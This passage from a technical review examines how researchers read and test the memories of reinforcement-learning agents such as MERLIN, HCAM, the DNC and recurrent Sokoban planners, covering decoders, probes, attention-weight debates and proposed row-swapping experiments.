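Another experiment shows why an agent can read a memory of an important event without using it to choose its current action. The agent could pick up a key in the first phase and needed it to open a door in the last. In front of the door, the best action was to walk towards it, with or without the key. The agent still read its memories from the first phase, because the reward it should predict depended on whether it had picked up the key. Training used these reads to reward picking up the key.

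Hung and colleagues also warn that strong reads can occur when no earlier event deserves credit, which biases training. On a set of tasks without long delays, adding the method made little difference to many and slightly worsened performance on one.

### Events that last more than one step

A row that covers one step is a poor record of an event that takes many steps. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) test this with a ballet in *Towards mental time travel*. The agent watches up to eight dancers perform one after another. Each dance lasts 16 steps, and no single step is enough to identify it. The agent then has to go to the dancer who performed a particular dance, such as a square.

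Their agent uses a Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory, or HCAM, which cuts the past into chunks of fixed length. It stores each chunk as a full sequence, along with a summary that is the average of its steps. The agent reads at two levels. It first compares a key with all the summaries, which gives each chunk a relevance *R*, with the relevances summing to 1. It then looks inside only the *k* most relevant chunks:

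result = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ · attention(*x*, *C*ᵢ), summed over the *k* most relevant chunks

Here *x* is the current input and *C*ᵢ is the sequence of steps in chunk *i*. "Attention" is the content-based read that transformers use, applied to the steps of one chunk. The agent's memory network has four layers, and each performs this two-level read.

With eight dances and short delays, HCAM chose the right dancer 98% of the time. A gated transformer of the kind Parisotto, Song and colleagues introduced scored 66%, even though it could read the whole episode. An LSTM scored 25%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. HCAM could also do well on this task when it selected just one chunk per read. Each layer then reads from a single identifiable stretch of time, so this setting would suit a researcher who wants to know which event the agent consulted.

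Lampinen and colleagues analysed HCAM's reads in a different task, in which the agent learns the names of three new objects, completes an unrelated task, and then has to pick up one of the objects by name. They ran four of these rounds in a row. In the first three tests, the agent had to recall a name from the same round, but in the fourth it had to recall a name from the first round, which it had never had to do in training. It chose correctly in 93 of 100 runs.

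For those 93 runs, they compared the weight on the first chunk of the first learning phase in the fourth test, where the agent needed this chunk, with its weight in the third test, where the agent did not. In all four layers, the chunk received more weight in the fourth test. They divided each weight by the average across chunks, so the growing number of memories does not explain the difference. This comparison is better evidence of retrieval than MERLIN's example reads, because it covers many runs and includes a test in which the agent should not retrieve the event.

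Lampinen and colleagues do not report which steps the agent attended to inside the chunk, so their result shows which chunk the retrieved event was in, but not which step. For two example runs, they plotted the weights from before the agent selected the *k* most relevant chunks, so the plots show weight on more chunks than the agent read.

They also ran the analysis on agents with a configuration error that gave them a much longer short-term memory than intended, so these agents may have recalled some things without using the chunks. With the error fixed, the agents still remembered names across rounds, though less well. On four rounds with no unrelated tasks in between, HCAM scored 83% and the transformer 49%.

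### When every memory consults every other

The agent in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) stores a different kind of event. Each entry in its memory is a transition, which records what the agent saw before a move, the action it took, and what it saw afterwards. The entries record individual moves, but the agent does not retrieve them one by one.

The agent uses a planner called an Episodic Planning Network. The planner attaches the current goal to every memory entry, then updates each entry using information from all the others. It repeats this update several times with the same weights. After these updates, it adds the agent's current view to every entry, processes each one, and keeps the largest value in each position across the entries. The policy receives the resulting summary.

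Ritter and colleagues tested the agent on street-level photographs of city neighbourhoods it had never visited. It saw pictures of its current view and its goal, and received a new goal each time it arrived. In 200 steps, it reached 28.7 goals, while MERLIN and a similar agent reached no more than 14.5 and an LSTM agent reached 10.0. Since MERLIN also has an episodic memory, Ritter and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the planner.

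To find out what the planner computes, the researchers froze it and trained decoders on its output to predict the distance from a random position to a random goal. They gave the planner a memory with every transition in a neighbourhood, and trained a separate decoder for each number of planner repetitions from one to six. With more repetitions, the decoders became accurate at longer distances, and in one neighbourhood the area where they could predict the distance spread outwards from the goal. All the decoders were the same size, so the improvement must come from the planner's extra repetitions rather than a more powerful decoder.

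These results show how the planner turns separate moves into something like a map of distances, but not which moves mattered for a particular decision. The researchers supplied a complete set of transitions for the decoding, whereas a real agent has only those it has experienced.

Recording the reads would not easily fill this gap. After 200 steps, each of the 200 entries reads from all the others, which gives about 40,000 weights per repetition, or about 160,000 per action with the four repetitions used in training. After the first repetition, the entries also contain information from one another, so when the agent puts a large weight on the entry for one move, it may be retrieving information about several other moves.

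## Can as much be read from an LSTM state?

An LSTM state may contain the same facts as an external memory, even though it has no rows or cells to inspect. Wayne and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in the large building where MERLIN keeps returning to the same goal. They trained decoders to locate the goal from the internal numbers of three agents: MERLIN, an agent with only an LSTM, and RL-MEM, which writes one row per step like MERLIN but learns what to write from reward alone.

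Each decoder was a small network that divided the floor into 15 by 15 squares and estimated how likely each square was to contain the goal. For MERLIN, the estimates were off by an average of 1.67 units, counted as the sum of the distances along the two axes. If the goal were equally likely to be anywhere, a decoder that always chose the middle square would be off by about 7.5 units. The estimates improved as MERLIN made more visits. The decoders for the other two agents were less accurate, though the paper's text doesn't give their scores. A decoder that received only the output of MERLIN's image encoder also did worse, so the current view alone does not explain the result.

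### Three differences at once

The three agents differed in more than their memories. The sizes in this table follow from the published sizes of each agent's LSTM, rows and read heads:

| Agent | What the decoder received | Numbers received | Goal visits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | State variable, predictor's LSTM state, three reads | 1,912 | 24 |
| RL-MEM | LSTM state, three reads | 1,112 | 11 |
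| LSTM agent | LSTM state | 512 | 11 |

The decoder received the current state variable, the LSTM state and the three vectors that MERLIN's heads had just read from external memory, but not the memory's rows. Any of these inputs, including the LSTM state alone, could have supplied the goal's position, so the result doesn't show that the position came from the external memory.

MERLIN also had more opportunities to learn the goal's position. It reached the goal every 3.75 seconds on average, and the other agents every 8.2 seconds, so at a typical moment it had made more visits and seen the goal more recently. Comparing the agents after the same number of visits would remove only the first advantage. It could also hide a real difference, since MERLIN may make more visits because it has a better record of where the goal is.

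RL-MEM is the most informative comparison because it has an external memory and still did worse than MERLIN. Its error signals, like MERLIN's, travel back through only 20 steps. When Wayne and colleagues made this window ten times longer, RL-MEM improved on a few tasks but still did not match MERLIN. This suggests that MERLIN's predictive training matters, and that adding an external memory is not enough to make the goal's position readable.

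Predictive training might be enough to make an LSTM state contain the goal's position, even without an external memory. Wayne and colleagues trained a version of MERLIN that could have tested this. It had no external memory, and its predictor and policy were separate LSTMs. It performed much worse than the full agent. They report no decoding from it, so we don't know whether its LSTM state contained the goal's position.

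### One instruction, two places to look

A comparison within a single agent avoids most of these problems. In the task where a written instruction disappears after five steps, Wayne and colleagues trained separate decoders on the predictor's LSTM state, on its reads, and on both together. Each decoder had to identify both the room colour, out of 7, and the object colour, out of 13, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. They trained new decoders for every time step and tested them on 1,500 further episodes. In the text, they discuss only the combined decoders, which succeeded throughout the episode.

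The reads and the LSTM state come from the same agent in the same episodes, so a difference in accuracy can't be due to one agent being better at the task. It could still be due to size, since the reads have 1,200 numbers and the LSTM state has 512.

The LSTM also receives the memory reads as input, and its state produces the keys for the next reads. If a decoder finds the instruction in the LSTM state at step 300, the instruction may have been there since step 5, or the agent may have read it from a memory row at step 299. Blocking all reads after step 5 and decoding the LSTM state again would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such test.

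### A map in the state of a blind agent

The best evidence for the LSTM comes from the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which had no external memory. At each step, the agent received the goal's position and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting point. The blind agents reached the goal about as often as an agent with a depth camera (95.1% against 94.0%), but took longer routes. On a measure of path efficiency that gives full marks only for the shortest path, they scored 62.9%, against 83.0% for the agent with the camera.

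To see whether the agents had built maps, Wijmans and colleagues gave the LSTM state from the end of each episode to a decoder network, which drew a floor plan of the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Neither the agent nor the decoder had seen these houses in training. The researchers scored each plan by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true free space divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for states from an LSTM with random weights.

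These plans are rough, and part of each one comes from the decoder. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the decoder often drew a parallel wall on the other side, which the agent had never touched. Drawing that wall takes general knowledge of how houses are built as well as the agent's state, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline decoder, trained on states from agents with random weights, could learn the same general knowledge, so the 20-point difference must come from what the trained agents had stored.

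They then tested whether another agent could use the state. A second blind agent of the same design began at the first agent's starting point, but with the first agent's final LSTM state. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This gap overstates the value of the state, partly because the second agent did not attempt the episodes in which the first had failed. In a fairer comparison, with second agents that began with an empty state or an untrained agent's state, the transplanted state raised efficiency by about 13 points. It helped just as much on the trip back from the goal to the start. The second agent left out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited, so it was not just replaying the first agent's moves.

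The transplant provides stronger evidence than the floor plans because the state changed how an agent moved. But the second agent had learned to use such states, so its success doesn't prove that the first agent used the same information. The evidence about the first agent comes from limiting its memory to the most recent observations. Its performance kept improving as the limit rose to about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

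Not everything the agent did remained readable. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover where the agent was a given number of steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the state came from a different episode. The decoders were less accurate for positions on detours, which are stretches of the path that roughly form a loop. They conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal. MERLIN would have written a row for every step of a detour and kept those rows at least until its memory was full.

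A decoder's accuracy can also drop when the state still holds the information but encodes it differently. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) discusses this problem for an LSTM agent that steers an uncrewed aircraft. Once the agent regains control after an override, a probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse for this reason or because the state has lost information, so the paper also fits a separate probe to the interrupted flights. The equivalent check for the blind agents would be to train a decoder only on detours.

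It's also unclear whether floor plans can be read from the states of agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the analysis on an agent with a depth camera, the trained agent's state scored 40.1%, slightly below the 42.9% of an untrained one. On another measure, which gives equal weight to free and blocked space, the trained agent scored higher, at 61.8% to 53.1%. They consider the result inconclusive. An agent that can see the walls may have less need to remember them. MERLIN and the Neural Map agents also see their surroundings, so we can't assume from the blind agents' results that an LSTM agent in their place would have kept a map.

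Other studies have found spatial information in recurrent states, though not in the form of a floor plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* decoded the agent's position relative to the centre of its coordinates with accuracy that rose during training, while accuracy for egocentric distance stayed at chance. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) found single numbers in a recurrent state that responded to one region, branch or path of a maze. It shows selected examples, so it is unclear how much of the state is organised this way. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), an agent that kept its recurrent state after reaching a goal took shorter routes on later attempts. The paper notes that this improvement alone can't show whether the agent had encoded spatial relationships or relied on memorised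 patterns.

### Looking at a state without a decoder

A decoder can find only the information it was trained to look for. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) took a more open-ended approach with *DRLViz*, a tool for browsing a recurrent state. Their agent plays Doom and has to collect four items in a fixed order. Its state consists of 128 numbers and comes from a GRU rather than an LSTM. The tool draws the state as a heat map with one row per number and one column per step, next to the agent's view, its path and the probabilities of its actions. Users can sort the rows, for example by how much they change during a chosen period.

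Three researchers tried the tool, including the one who had designed the agent and the task. They found several numbers that seemed to work like switches. Two changed at about the time the agent picked up the third item, the health pack, and kept their new values until the end of the episode. Another was negative until the green armour came into view and positive from then on. The researcher who found it thought at first that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. The red armour had been in view from the start of that episode. In another episode, which began with no armour in view, the number started near zero, so he concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, not just the green armour.

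The three researchers found no record of places in the state. The agent entered the same dead end twice, and one researcher concluded that it had not stored the dead end. In another episode, the last item came into view before the agent was allowed to collect it, and the state did not visibly change. All three thought the agent remembered which items it had collected, but not where it had seen the others.

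When the EgoMap agent saw an item too early in a similar task, by contrast, the item left a coloured patch on the map. The GRU agent may have stored its item as small changes in many of its 128 numbers, which a person looking at a heat map would easily miss. In that case, the map would be easier to read. But the GRU agent may also never have stored the item, so that there was nothing to find. A decoder trained to predict the item's position could tell these two cases apart. Jaunet and colleagues did not train one, and they present what the researchers found as hypotheses to test by other means.

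Jaunet and colleagues ran one intervention, using an agent with 512 numbers in its state and an easier task. They set the less active half of the numbers to zero. The agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full state, and collected about as many health packs. Much of a recurrent state may therefore be unnecessary for the task, and a heat map doesn't directly show which parts matter. They also warn that in a state with more than about 1,000 numbers, each would get less than a pixel on the screen, and the blind agents' state had 3,072.

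### When the state has the shape of the board

Some recurrent networks arrange their state as a grid, which gives each part of the state an address even without a separate memory. Researchers have studied such networks closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three LSTM layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 by 8 board. Convolutions update the numbers for each square using those of its neighbours. The whole grid changes at every step, so there is no write weighting to record.

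Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict what would happen at each square later in the episode. One probe predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would arrive there and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares helped little. The agent's plan for a square is therefore mostly stored at that square.

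They also changed the plan. A probe learns one vector *w* for each answer, such as "up" or "never", and adding this vector to the numbers *g* at a square pushes the agent towards that answer:

*g* ← *g* + *w*

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already reported that a probe for box movements could be used to alter the actions of a similar agent.

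A network of this kind has been read even without a trained probe. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by eye. They could label 75 and saw no pattern in the other 21. Many channels stand for a direction, so that a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. To check the labels, they edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, compared with 82.5% for a trained probe. For the channels that represent the agent's own movements, it worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for a probe.

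They also erased the information that groups of channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing it from the 59 channels they had linked to paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5%. Few of the external memories described so far have had their labels tested this thoroughly.

A spatial layout may therefore help a reader answer questions about places more than a separate store does. MERLIN has a separate store but no spatial layout, and its designers needed the simulator's log to connect rows with places. In the Sokoban network, anyone can find the numbers that belong to a given square.

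Sokoban is an unusually easy case, though. The agent sees the whole board from above at every step, in the same arrangement as its state. An agent that looks down a corridor first has to work out which cell its view belongs to, which is why the Neural Map needs a position signal. The Sokoban agent also doesn't need to remember anything out of sight, and Bush and colleagues decoded its plan for future moves. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed. A better test of the layout's effect would train an ordinary LSTM and a grid-shaped one in the same maze, with most of it out of view, and compare what decoders of equal size could recover from each.

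### Decoders, labels and dates

Training a decoder can take very little compute or a fair amount. The Sokoban probes had 160 weights, while Wijmans and colleagues trained a deep network on eight graphics processors to draw their floor plans. An external memory doesn't remove the need to train a decoder, because a cell of the Neural Map is also a list of unlabelled numbers. MERLIN is a partial exception, since it includes a network that can turn the first half of a row back into an image.

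A decoder also needs labels, the correct answers it is trained on. A simulator can supply some of these, such as positions and floor plans, but not all. Wijmans and colleagues, for example, had to mark the detours by hand in 216 episodes. An external memory makes some labels easier to get, because the layout of a map, or a log of where the agent was at each write, links every cell or row to a place. Finding out what the agent recorded about that place still requires ordinary labels.

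The clearest difference is that an LSTM state doesn't show when the information in it was stored. If a decoder finds the tile's colour in the state at step 200, the agent may have seen the tile at step 5 or step 150. In MERLIN, until the memory is full, the row number shows when each entry was originally written.

Researchers can recover some dates from an LSTM with extra work. They can save the state at every step and find when a fact first becomes decodable. The users of DRLViz did this by eye when they noticed a number change as an item came into view. Saving the states works best for facts that appear suddenly and stay in the same form. Researchers can also decode where the agent was a fixed number of steps earlier, as Wijmans and colleagues did. They needed a separate decoder for each delay, with delays ranging from 1 to 256 steps. To get clearer pictures of the agent's past path, they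 trained another decoder, which marked every visited place on one map but gave no times.

A recurrent state can develop a rough ordering in time without a designer building it in. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a Sokoban agent had separate channels for moves in the near and more distant future. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is finished, and then a short-term channel takes over. This ordering covers only future moves, so it doesn't show when the agent saw something in the past.

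## When do the reads mislead, and how can one check?

A read can fall on the right row without affecting the agent's decision, because the controller may already hold the same information. Other reads affect the decision but don't mean what they seem to.

### The controller can bypass the memory

In a DNC, the output is the sum of two parts:

*y* = *v* + *W r*

The controller computes *v* on its own, *r* contains the vectors the heads have just read, and *W* is a trained weight matrix. If training leaves *W* close to zero, the reads barely affect the current output, however sharply they pick out a row. MERLIN can also bypass its reads, because its last layers before the action also receive the state variable and the policy's LSTM state.

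La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) faced this problem in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, when they tried to explain the answers of a simplified DNC. In one of their tasks, the Story Cloze Test, the network reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. It was right 72.1% of the time, the same as an LSTM without external memory in earlier work. The task evidently doesn't require an external memory, although that LSTM had four times as many units as their controller, so the controller might not have done as well alone.

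La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their network could learn to ignore its memory on some stories, and that this would be hard to detect. To make it less likely, they used Bypass Dropout, a method from *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018). During training, it sets random parts of the controller's output to zero before they reach the final layer, which encourages the network to use its reads. Some information can still reach the final layer without going through memory. If each number has a 20% chance of being set to zero and three numbers hold the same fact, all three are zeroed less than 1% of the time.

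La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, suggests checking individual predictions with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the read vector changed slightly. For an agent, the check must also cover later actions, because a read with no effect on the current action can still enter the LSTM state and affect an action many steps later.

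### Blends that look like matches

A row can stand out in a plot and still supply only a small part of the read. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, found one reason for this in the DNC. A key usually describes only part of a row, since the network uses it to retrieve the rest, but cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole row, including the part that the key leaves out.

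Suppose each row has sixteen numbers, and the network uses the first as a tag for the start of a sequence. One row has a tag of 1, eight other numbers equal to 1, and zeros elsewhere, so its vector length is 3. A key that contains only the tag has a similarity of 1/3 to this row. It would have a similarity of 1 to a row with a tag of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere, so the read would favor the row with the weaker tag.

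Even without such a competitor, the read is a blend of all the rows. If the other fifteen rows have no tag, at a key strength of 5 the tagged row gets 26% of the weight and each of the others gets about 5%. The tagged row would be clearly visible in a plot, although three quarters of the read comes from the other rows.

To fix this, Csordás and Schmidhuber had the controller output a mask, which multiplies both the key and the rows before the comparison. With a mask that keeps only the tag, the tagged row has a similarity of 1 and gets 91% of the weight. They tested the mask on a task where the network stored pairs of words and had to return one word when given the other. When the questions switched from the first words to the second, the mask switched to a nearly complementary part of the row. A recorded mask therefore also shows which part of a row the network was matching, which can't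 be seen in the DNC's ordinary records.

The same fault could affect MERLIN, which uses cosine similarity without a mask. A newly written row has a blank second half, so a key that describes only how a place looked can match it perfectly. If the second half later grows to half the length of the first, the key's similarity to that row can be at most 0.89. At a key strength of 10, a new row then gets nearly three times the weight of an older one whose first half matches equally well. This would favour recently written rows, and so places close to the agent. Wayne and colleagues do not report the keys, so it is unclear whether this contributed to the head that reads near the agent.

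Another remedy is to remove small weights. In a later design for classifying images, La Rosa replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that can give a row a weight of exactly zero. A read may then still blend rows, but only a few, which a researcher can list.

### Rows that should be gone, and links that blur

Csordás and Schmidhuber found two more faults, both in parts of the DNC that MERLIN and the Neural Map don't have. First, freeing a row leaves its contents in place, so a content-based read can still find it. When the network copies several sequences in turn, it may tag the start of each one in the same way. On the second sequence, the old start and the new one then match the key equally well. The network has failed to separate the two sequences, but a researcher might think it was comparing them.

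The repair shrinks a row's contents towards zero when the network frees that row. Cosine similarity normally ignores a vector's length, but programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When a row is nearly blank, that constant dominates the denominator, and the similarity falls to almost zero.

The other fault affects the links that record the order of writes. If a write spreads over several rows, the links blur, and following them repeatedly makes the blur worse. If each step keeps 80% of the weight on the right row, about a third remains there after five steps. Csordás and Schmidhuber sharpen the result by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. With a power of 3, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.98 and 0.02.

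With both repairs, the network solved a long version of the copying task that the original DNC could not. The researchers suspect that the DNC had managed shorter versions by using a different key for each sequence, but say this is hard to prove because people can't easily interpret the keys and the written vectors. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, the mask and the repair to freed rows reduced the average error from 16.9% to 9.5%, but sharpening didn't help.

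The sharpening experiment also affects how to interpret a recorded read mode. On the same input, the network without sharpening found its rows almost entirely by content, while the network with sharpening followed the links for every sequence. The first network may have relied on content only because its links were too blurred to be useful, so its recording alone does not show that copying calls for content-based reads.

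### One row, several moments

Even a read with all its weight on one row may retrieve information from several moments. RL-MEM, the comparison agent that learns from reward alone, writes a vector computed from its LSTM state, so the row for step 300 can contain anything the LSTM has carried forward from earlier steps. La Rosa saw this effect in his network, which also has an LSTM controller. When he scored words by how often the network read their rows, the highest scores sometimes went to later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence. He attributes this to the LSTM holding similar information at consecutive steps.

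A row in MERLIN's memory can also combine information from different moments, even before the retroactive updates. The state variable depends partly on the predictor's latest reads, so if the predictor retrieves the sight of a goal while the agent is in an empty corridor, the row for the corridor may include information about the goal. A later read of that row would look like a memory of the corridor, even though it may also retrieve information about the goal.

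To test whether later rows repeat earlier information, a researcher could train a decoder to find one fact, such as the colour of a tile, in every row of an episode. If only the rows from when the tile was in view contain the colour, a read of those rows is easy to interpret. If all later rows contain it too, a read of any of them could supply the colour, and the researcher can no longer tell from the row number when the agent saw it.

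### Same view, same row

MERLIN tends to read a row near the place where it wrote that row. It could do this even without representing where anything is, because its reads depend only on content and the same place usually looks the same. A key built from the current view will match rows with similar views, most of which the agent wrote nearby.

Comparing two of the navigation tasks suggests that views matter a great deal to MERLIN. In the standard task, where the agent can see a fixed skyline of skyscrapers, MERLIN reached the goal 40 times in 90 seconds. Without the skyline, it reached the goal 29 times. The LSTM agent and RL-MEM each averaged 24 visits in both versions. The skyline may have improved MERLIN's reads by making the views from different rooms easier to tell apart. But it could also have helped as a compass, and Wayne and colleagues do not report how the reads changed.

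Recognising a room by its appearance is a good way to find a goal, so matching by view isn't necessarily a defect. But the agent may have stored a collection of views rather than a record of the places themselves, in which case it would probably confuse two places that look alike.

### The dispute over attention

Language researchers have argued about a similar question since 2019. Many text models encode each word as a vector, give each vector a weight with softmax, and pass on the weighted sum. This is the same calculation as a content-based read, with words instead of rows. The weights, called attention, are often presented as showing which words led to the model's answer.

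In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea mainly on models that encode text with a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text forwards and backwards. The models classified reviews, tweets, news and medical records, answered questions, and judged how two sentences were related.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in the output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for an LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler model that encoded each word separately. They suspect that the LSTM caused the difference, because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text, while the attention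 plot assigns each vector to a single word.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else the same. In one negative film review, the model had put a lot of weight on "waste". They found very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", that gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it changed predictions considerably for medical records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

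Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them. The trained model might never produce the alternative weights, so it is unclear what they show about it. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that those weights might be unlikely under the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests for when attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they trained models to use different weights instead of altering the weights by hand. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they found alternatives this way, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation. The review also describes a method for training models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them.

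Some of these lessons apply to navigation agents, though none of the models was one. Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM applies directly to RL-MEM, whose rows come from an LSTM state, but less to the frame store of Oh and colleagues, which encodes each frame separately. The diabetes result suggests that weights are more informative when little of the input matters, as in the tile maze, where only the tile shows which goal is right. A film review, by contrast, may express the same opinion in many places, so a model can classify the review from almost any of them.

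Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to experiments on agents. If a researcher rearranges the read weights by hand, the controller may receive a vector unlike any in its training, and the agent might fail only because that vector was unfamiliar. It is usually better to change the maze or the contents of a row and let the agent compute its own weights.

### Tracing reads back to inputs

La Rosa and colleagues developed memory tracking, a method that turns recorded reads and writes into testable explanations. They first simplified the DNC so that each memory row would usually correspond to one input. Their network writes to unused rows while any remain, has no links between rows, and does not feed its reads back into the controller.

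The version in La Rosa's thesis counts a row as written at a given step if its write weight is above the average for all rows and among the *k* highest. Reads follow the same rule, with a separate *k*. The method then links each row counted as read to the input that wrote it, and scores each input by the number of times its rows count as read while the network makes its decision.

Read weights sum to 1, so with 512 rows the average weight is about 0.2%. Under this rule, a row with 0.3% of the weight could count as read, and would add as much to the score as a row with 60%.

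In the story task, La Rosa and colleagues ranked the four sentences by score, then gave the network only one sentence and checked whether it chose the same ending as with the full story. On the test set, it did so 63.8% of the time with the top-ranked sentence, 55.6% with a random one and 53.6% with the lowest-ranked one. Guessing would give 50%. The ranking therefore contains some information, but the network chose a different ending in over a third of cases when given only the top sentence. La Rosa and colleagues nonetheless describe the top-ranked sentences as sufficient for the network to reproduce its answer.

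The result also depends on how many rows count as read at each step. On the development set, the network repeated its original choice at these rates:

| Rows counted per step | With the top-ranked sentence | With the lowest-ranked sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| 25 | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| All above the threshold | 40.0% | 48.9% |

The order reverses in the last row, where the "best" sentence explains the choice less well than the "worst". The network and its reads are the same in every row, and only the researchers' definition of a read changes.

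They also edited the sentences of one story, in which a woman meets a man through an online game. The network was 89% confident in the happy ending. Changing the last sentence, which received 39% of the reads, lowered that confidence to 61%. Changing the second sentence, which received 21% of the reads, had no effect. This is only one story, but it's a clear case of the network often reading rows whose content made no difference to its answer.

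La Rosa added two checks to test whether the scores reflected something the network had learned. In an untrained network, the top and bottom sentences did about equally well (56% and 55%), as expected. After training on shuffled labels, the top sentence did worse than the bottom one (52% against 63%). The top sentence's advantage therefore depends on training with correct labels.

The second task was a modified T-maze. Each step of a corridor shows a symbol that suggests a turn, but only one symbol is right, and the starting position indicates which. La Rosa treated this as a classification problem with 2,000 examples, so the network did not have to explore or find its way. He checked whether the row for the relevant step was among the two most-read rows when the network chose its turn. The row was among them more often as training went on and the network's reward rose, which fits the idea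 that the network had learned to use it. But the reward and the reads could have improved together without one causing the other. Neither task involves navigation, so they show how to evaluate such a method rather than how well it would work on an agent like MERLIN.

### What happened without MERLIN's memory

MERLIN performed much worse without its external memory, but only modestly worse without the retroactive updates. Wayne and colleagues also tested two versions that kept the memory but changed what the predictor learned. One no longer predicted the return, and the other predicted only the return, without reconstructing its observations. Both changes hurt performance more than removing the retroactive updates did.

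These results show that the memory helps MERLIN, but they tell us less about how a trained MERLIN uses its reads. Wayne and colleagues present them as learning curves, so they apparently trained each version from the start. A version that never had a memory may have learned a different strategy. Testing what the trained agent relies on would require interfering with its memory after training, and they report no such experiment.

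Other researchers have changed trained networks in related ways. *Attention or memory?* replaced stored observations with random ones, and Wijmans and colleagues moved an LSTM state from one agent to another. In 2025, Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues each changed the moves of Sokoban agents by editing the agents' plans. But those plans were in grid-shaped recurrent states, so the Sokoban experiments don't test the reads of a separate memory.

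### Changing rows and reads

The experiments described here are proposals for agents such as MERLIN and the Neural Map agent.

To test whether an agent needs a row, one can delete it by setting its read weight to zero and rescaling the others. Filling the row with zeros is less clean, because softmax still gives a blank row some weight. Deleting one row would probably not be enough for MERLIN, which writes fifteen rows a second and so has many near-copies. One could instead delete every row written while the goal was in view and, as a separate control, delete an equal number of other rows that the agent reads just as heavily. If only the first deletion makes the agent slower to return to the goal, it needs those rows. If neither does, the agent can manage without them, perhaps because the goal's position is also in its LSTM state or in later rows. It may still have been using the deleted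 rows before the deletion.

In MERLIN's 90-second tasks, swapping two complete rows should change nothing once their retroactive updates have faded, because content-based reads ignore row numbers. A researcher could therefore use a swap to check that the editing software works. In the Neural Map, swapping two cells would also leave the context read the same, but the global read depends on where each cell is. If the agent then looks for a goal in the wrong corner, it uses the layout of the map. If it behaves as before, it may rely on the context read alone, or those two cells may not matter.

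A more revealing test for MERLIN would be to swap only the second halves of the rows. One could do this with the rows for a good object and a bad one, in the task where that half reveals an object's value. If MERLIN then approached the bad object and avoided the good one, it would be using the stored values. If its behavior didn't change, it might be getting the values from its LSTM state.

**Replacing a read** leaves the rows intact and changes only the vector that reaches the controller. In the tile maze, one could run the same maze with a blue tile and then with a green one, and record the reads when a goal comes into view. One would then give the agent in the blue maze the read from the green maze. If it switched to the other goal, the read must have carried the colour, and the agent must have used it. If it did not, the colour may have reached the decision by another route. The replacement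 should continue for several steps, because the agent could otherwise repeat the read a moment later. MERLIN's policy and predictor would need separate tests, since both read from the memory.

**Shuffling the labels that link rows to places** checks the analysis without changing the agent. For MERLIN's goal head, one would assign the recorded positions to the wrong rows and recalculate the centre of mass. If the centre were still about as close to the goal, the original result would reflect where the agent spent its time rather than what the head selected. Wang and colleagues used wrong labels for a similar purpose when they studied networks that reverse a sequence. Since neighbouring rows come from neighbouring places, shifting all the labels by a fixed number of steps would be fairer than mixing them completely. A clear difference between the results with real and shifted labels would show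 that the head favours certain places, but not whether it finds them by their appearance.

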